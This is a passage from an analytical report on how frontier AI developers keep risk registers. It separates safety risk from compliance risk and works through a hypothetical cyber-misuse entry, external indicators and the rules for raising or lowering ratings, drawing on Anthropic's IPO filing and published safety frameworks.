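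A safety rating should depend on the safeguards a company uses, whichever document describes them. But a company can more easily drop a safeguard that appears only in its voluntary policy, so the register should identify those safeguards.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the public in the US must warn investors about what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk section is 69,800 words long, about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

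Many of the regulatory risks in Anthropic's IPO filing come from the company's relations with the US government. Anthropic warns of investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and enforcement that similar rivals might not face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The filing also lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the possible return of export controls, the White House's framework for checking models before release, and antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

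Two of the warnings describe cases where caution about safety raises a company's legal risk. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

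The other warning concerns openness. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for scrutinising it more closely than less transparent competitors. A company that managed only its compliance risk would respond by disclosing less, which would leave the public and other developers with less warning of dangers.

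The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models acting harmfully without human intervention. It also says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Chakravorti objects that such harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti keeps a public register of 103 AI risks that identifies who was harmed, and wants Anthropic to publish a similar "Public Risk Statement".

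This criticism describes the prospectus fairly but is weaker when applied to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, and the company assesses the danger to the public in its Risk Reports. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty gives directors a reason to consider harm that never becomes a cost to the company, but it doesn't specify how much weight such harm should get. A risk team should not copy its ratings from a prospectus, because a harm that nobody could trace to Anthropic would hardly count there.

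### Repeal, common rules and paperwork

If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, compliance risk would fall at once, but the effect on safety would depend on which measures developers had taken only because of the law. SB 53 does not prescribe particular filters, so a company that uses them for its own reasons would probably keep them. Companies would be more likely to stop writing incident reports, which cost them money and mostly benefit other developers and defenders. A risk team can prepare for this by marking the measures in its register that the company takes only because the law requires them.

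A developer that kept all its safeguards might still have to raise its absolute risk rating if its rivals dropped their safeguards. If Congress replaced the state laws with twice-yearly audits, as the June draft proposes, safety risk might fall instead, because outside auditors could check whether safeguards work, which a published framework cannot show.

A law that binds every developer weakens the parity argument, because companies can no longer point to a rival with fewer safeguards. In the earlier example of 100 criminal groups, 75 had switched to a rival's model without safeguards, and the expected number of successful attacks was 0.80 a year. If the rival's model had been closed and a law had made the rival adopt equally good safeguards, each group's chance of success would be 0.2% with either model, and the expected number would fall to 0.20. If the first developer then illegally dropped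 its safeguards and all the groups came back to it, the number would rise to 1.00. The law would lower the total risk and make each company's safeguards more valuable, since they would again prevent 0.80 attacks a year instead of 0.20.

The law would achieve much less against an open-weight rival, because the 75 groups would keep the copies they had already downloaded. A national law would also leave out foreign developers unless it covered every model offered in the country, and even then criminals could download a banned model from abroad.

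Common rules matter to Anthropic's plans. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would admit such evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay, which went somewhat further than that. A company that would accept a longer delay under a common rule has a good reason to support the rule, but its rating should not be based on the assumption that the rule will pass.

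A developer can also remove its compliance risk without reducing its safety risk if the law requires only that it publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which gives a regulator little to verify.

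These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a company with good safeguards may score low because it describes them badly. Publishing the frameworks still has some value, because outsiders can see what each company has promised and press those that lag to catch up. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Much depends on how California applies SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

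### Whether liability makes compliance a fair proxy

Some economists and lawyers would object that a company needs only one rating. If courts make a company pay for all the harm it causes, its expected legal costs equal the expected harm, so managers who minimise those costs will also protect the public. Courts can look at results instead of documents and respond to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show. Managers may also take a legal bill more seriously than an estimate of harm to strangers. Operational losses fell at banks that had to hold capital against them.

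The argument is sound if victims always win and the company can always pay. In practice:

*expected payments = expected harm × chance that victims win × share of the damages that the company can pay*

Suppose criminals use a model for frauds that cost people $50 million a year, and victims win compensation for a fifth of this because the rest is too hard to trace to the model. The company behind the model expects to pay $10 million, so its compliance rating reflects only 20% of the harm. Tracing is even harder when attackers combine several models or run a private copy of an open one. Winshell's account of SB 53 suggests that lawmakers are not closing this gap, since they gave up liability provisions to get the bill passed.

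The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. If victims won every case and took all of those funds, the company's expected payment would be $131 million a year, or about 13% of the harm. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, which gives managers another reason to be careful. But once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company, further damage adds nothing to the company's loss. Insurance could raise the limit, but Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover such an event.

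Legal costs can also exceed the harm. A company may pay a fine for a late report that endangered nobody, or spend years defending a lawsuit that it wins. Compliance risk is therefore a reasonable proxy for frequent, moderate harms that victims can trace, such as a leak of customers' data, but a poor one for the severe harms that frontier developers rate. Entries rated high for safety risk and low for compliance risk most need attention, because the company has little legal reason to act on them.

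## Combining the signals in one risk rating

A register needs separate ratings for safety risk and compliance risk so that it can show when an entry is high on the first and low on the second. The safety rating also needs two columns, one for absolute risk and one for the developer's own contribution to it.

### A cyber entry through one year

A hypothetical developer runs a closed model and keeps a register entry for break-ins by criminals who use AI. Each column gives an expected yearly amount in dollars. The developer's contribution is the part of absolute risk that would disappear if it withdrew its model and the people misusing that model switched to the best open-weight one.

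All the numbers are assumptions. In January, 50 criminal groups get past the safeguards on the developer's closed model, and 200 use open-weight models, which lag by eight months. Each group makes four attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time with the closed model and 2% of the time with an open-weight one. That makes 10 successes a year with the closed model and 16 with open-weight models, or $26 million of harm. If the developer withdrew its model, the 50 groups would switch to open-weight models and still succeed four times a year, so the closed model adds $6 million of harm. Compliance risk is $2 million, half from possible fines under a state law on incident reports and half from lawsuits.

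| Event | Absolute risk | Own contribution | Compliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: starting point | $26 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| March: the lag falls from eight months to four | $34 million ↑ | $4 million ↓ | $2 million |
| June: threat reports name the developer's model | $40 million ↑ | $6.4 million ↑ | $5 million ↑ |
| September: a software supplier halves its patching time | $36 million ↓ | $5.8 million ↓ | $5 million |
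| November: the state repeals its reporting law | $36 million | $5.8 million | $4 million ↓ |

In March, a new open-weight model halves the lag. The developer assumes that this raises the chance of success with open-weight models from 2% to 3% and that no group changes models. The 200 groups now succeed 24 times a year, so absolute risk rises. The developer's contribution falls because its 50 misusers could now do more without its model.

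The 3% is the least reliable number in the entry, since nobody can infer a criminal's chance of success directly from a test score. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between capability and risk are still hard to quantify. If the true figure were 2.5%, absolute risk would be $30 million and the developer's own contribution $5 million. At 4%, they would be $42 million and $2 million. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, but its direction stays the same as long as the new model helps attackers at all.

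In June, investigators describe break-ins by groups that the developer's monitoring had missed. The developer raises its estimate of misusers from 50 to 80, and all three columns go up, the last because the developer expects more lawsuits. The danger did not increase in June, because the January estimate was already too low. With 80 groups, the January figures would have been $32 million for absolute risk and $9.6 million for the developer's own contribution. The developer should restate them. Otherwise absolute risk appears to have risen by more than half since January, although it rose by a quarter, and the developer's own contribution appears to have grown slightly, although it shrank by a third.

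In September, a major supplier starts fixing flaws in 15 days instead of 30. The developer assumes that 30% of successful break-ins depend on unfixed flaws in this supplier's products, that faster fixes block half of those, and that attackers find another way in for a third of the blocked break-ins. Halving the patching time therefore reduces harm by only 10%. Compliance risk stays the same because the lawsuits concern earlier break-ins.

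The repeal in November immediately removes the $1 million of expected fines. The safety columns don't change that day, but the developer schedules a check for 90 days later to see whether it or its rivals have dropped any protections.

None of the columns measures how much harm the developer's safeguards prevent, so none of them alone can justify relaxing a filter.

### What to record for each indicator

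Campos and colleagues suggest adding an action plan with deadlines to each register entry. They also want developers to track external signals, such as greater use of language models in cybercrime or new tools that make models more useful. An external indicator needs a fuller description than an internal one, because an outside source can change its methods or stop publishing. For the invented developer, the descriptions might look like this:

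| | Parity | Threat actor activity | Societal defences | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Lag in months, and the best open-weight score on a fixed hacking test | Confirmed break-ins that used AI, by model | Median days until customers have installed a fix | Duties in force, and protections that exist only because of them |
| Source | The developer's own tests of open-weight models | Its monitoring and outside investigators | Supplier's data, checked against a security firm's scans | Lawyers and safety staff |
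| Frequency | Every major release, and at least quarterly | Monthly, and after any report that names the model | Quarterly | When a law passes, takes effect or ends |
| Uncertainty | Range of lags across different tests | Share of misuse that monitoring is likely to miss | Systems that the scans do not cover | How regulators and courts will apply the law |
| Limit | Lag under six months, or a score within five points of the developer's model | One confirmed serious case | Median above 20 days | Any change in a duty |
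| Action | Review the entry within 30 days | Review within seven days and search for similar accounts | Withdraw any credit for patching | Update compliance risk at once, review safety after 90 days |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that the test was wrong | Investigators withdraw the finding | Median below 15 days for two quarters | A new law or court ruling |

The developer removes the credit when the median patching time exceeds 20 days and restores it only when the median falls below 15. Without this gap, a median that alternated between 19 and 21 days would change the rating every quarter.

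A longer lag is not a reason to reverse an increase in the absolute risk rating. The lag can grow because closed models improve, while the open-weight model that caused the increase remains as capable as before. The rating for the developer's own contribution may then need to go up, since its newer models offer criminals more than open-weight models do.

### One cause counted twice, and other errors

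Several indicators may reflect the same event. After the March release, an insurer might report 50% more successful break-ins with open-weight models. The developer has already allowed for this by raising the chance of success from 2% to 3%. If the developer also raises its estimate of the harm from these models by 50%, it will put absolute risk at $46 million instead of $34 million. The insurer's figure supports the existing estimate but should not increase it. Developers can avoid this double counting by deciding in advance which factor in the calculation each indicator informs.

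Two threat reports may also share a source. Suppose the developer estimates a 20% chance that a certain gang is using its model, and a report naming the gang is three times as likely to appear if the gang is using the model as if it is not. Two independent reports raise the probability to 69%. If the second report just repeats the first, the probability should rise only to 43%.

Adding up the columns would also count the developer's own contribution to harm twice, because absolute risk already includes it. Compliance risk does not belong in the sum either.

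Averaging the indicator scores can hide a severe signal. For example, a developer using a scale of 1 to 5 might give open-weight parity a 2, threat actor activity a 5 because of a confirmed attack on a hospital, societal defences a 2 and regulation a 1. The average is 2.5, which looks moderate. Using the highest score instead would cause too many false alarms. If each of the four indicators has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, at least one will occur in about 34% of quarters. A severe score should therefore always lead to a review, in which people decide whether to raise the rating.

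Averaging can also hide rare disasters, so an attack on a power grid should have its own entry even if it adds no more to expected harm than ten ordinary break-ins.

Missing data can look like good news, particularly in a spreadsheet that treats blanks as zeros. If the security firm that reported on the developer's model stopped publishing in August, the count of new cases would fall to zero. The developer should then keep its estimate of 80 groups but widen the range around it, perhaps from 60–110 to 50–160. It should also set a date by which it must find another source or plan for the upper end of the range. In biology and AI research, where nobody has published a good data series on how far open-weight models lag, a developer should start with a wide range and not assume that the lag is large.

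### Whether lowering a rating should need stronger proof

Under one proposal, a risk team could raise a rating on any credible evidence but lower it only with stronger proof, independent approval, a published explanation and an expiry date. The March test would be enough to raise the absolute risk rating. To lower it in September, the developer would need data showing that customers were installing the fixes. The $4 million reduction would lapse after six months unless new data supported it.

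One reason is that some harm is irreversible. Suppose that relaxing a safeguard by mistake would cost the public $100 million, while keeping it needlessly would cost $5 million in blocked legitimate work. Relaxing it makes sense only if:

*chance that the risk is high × $100 million < chance that the risk is low × $5 million*

The chance that the risk is high must therefore be below 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it would only have to be below 50%.

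This is an argument for caution but not for treating increases and reductions differently. A developer that sees a 10% chance of high risk should keep the safeguard whether last month's rating was high or low. The better argument for treating them differently is that people who would gain from a lower rating may keep looking until they find evidence that suits them. Bank supervisors also tried to limit this kind of motivated reasoning. If a useless defence has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. An independent reviewer should therefore see every test, including those the defence failed.

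Changes to xAI's safety framework show why published reasons matter. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a commitment.

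Independent approval would require changes at many companies. Campos and colleagues want the executive who oversees risk management to be separate from the managers who own the risks, and auditors to report to the board. Of the twelve companies whose 2025 frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, requires both an oversight body and an independent assurance function to approve changes to the framework. The company must also publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. These rules apply equally to changes that tighten or loosen the framework, but they don't cover individual ratings.

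The cautious choice can also differ between columns. A high estimate of the open-weight model's ability raises absolute risk, but it lowers the developer's own contribution and so makes the developer's safeguards look less necessary. Under the proposal, the March test would justify raising absolute risk to $34 million immediately, while the developer's own contribution would stay at $6 million until someone independent had confirmed the result. The register should state that the two columns temporarily use different assumptions.

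The main drawback of a stricter standard for reductions is that ratings may keep rising. Suppose a company has 40 entries and wrongly raises four each year, but the strict standard lets it correct only one a year. After five years, 15 entries are too high. If nearly everything is rated "high", staff will stop using the ratings to set priorities. They may also hesitate to raise a rating if they know it will be hard to lower again, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

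A strict standard can also keep useful models from defenders. In the example, suppose that giving vetted security staff an unfiltered version would reduce harm by 5%, or $1.8 million a year, while leaks to criminals would add $0.5 million a year. The net benefit would be $1.3 million a year, so waiting six months for approval would cost the public $650,000.

Changes to the proposal could reduce these problems. An increase based on weak evidence could expire after 60 days unless someone confirmed it, so staff would be less reluctant to make one. Reviewers could have 30 days to decide on a reduction. Most importantly, the stricter standard should apply to relaxing safeguards, not to the estimates. The register would record the developer's best estimate, whether it had risen or fallen, and a separate rule would set how sure the developer must be before removing a protection. Compliance risk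 doesn't need such a rule, because the developer bears most of the consequences of a mistake.

### Published guidance and the lack of tests

Tse and colleagues have published one of the fuller methods for combining internal and external signals. Their method covers the conditions in which people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, what the model can do, and how resilient society is. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each part. This avoids crude averaging, but because the method sets no weights or limits, two teams could follow it and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

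Tse and colleagues also suggest that, after an open-weight release, developers track abuse of similar closed models, watch the modified versions that people publish, and share early warnings with others. They want developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different release threshold.

METR's template treats a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as a possible reason to reassess the framework, even if the company's own model was not involved. It also automatically exempts a model from its strict security measures if an open-weight model is more capable. A safer version of this exemption would compare the two models on each dangerous ability.

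*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the changing balance between open and closed models as one of four reasons for updating its risk assessment. In late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But the experiments the paper lists all test AI systems, and none measures the number of attackers or the strength of society's defences.

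Few developers' frameworks had gone further by 2025. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve frameworks tracked changes in outside risk, and ten scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly for considering its own progress in speeding up AI research, though that is not really an external signal. Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Under the study's published weights, external indicators account for only about 0.5% of a company's total score.

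None of these publications reports a test of whether external indicators make risk ratings more accurate. Researchers could test this by fixing a set of rules and applying them to the evidence available at earlier dates, as economists have done with warning signs of banking crises. For example, a rule requiring a review when the lag fell below six months would have triggered one in July 2026 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but not on its network test. Severe AI-assisted attacks are too rare to show whether such a rule predicts them, but researchers could check whether the reviews would have preceded increases in more common attacks.

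An easier test would be to give several teams the same evidence and ask each to complete the register entry independently. If their estimates of absolute risk ranged from $20 million to $200 million, a change from $40 million to $36 million would mean very little.
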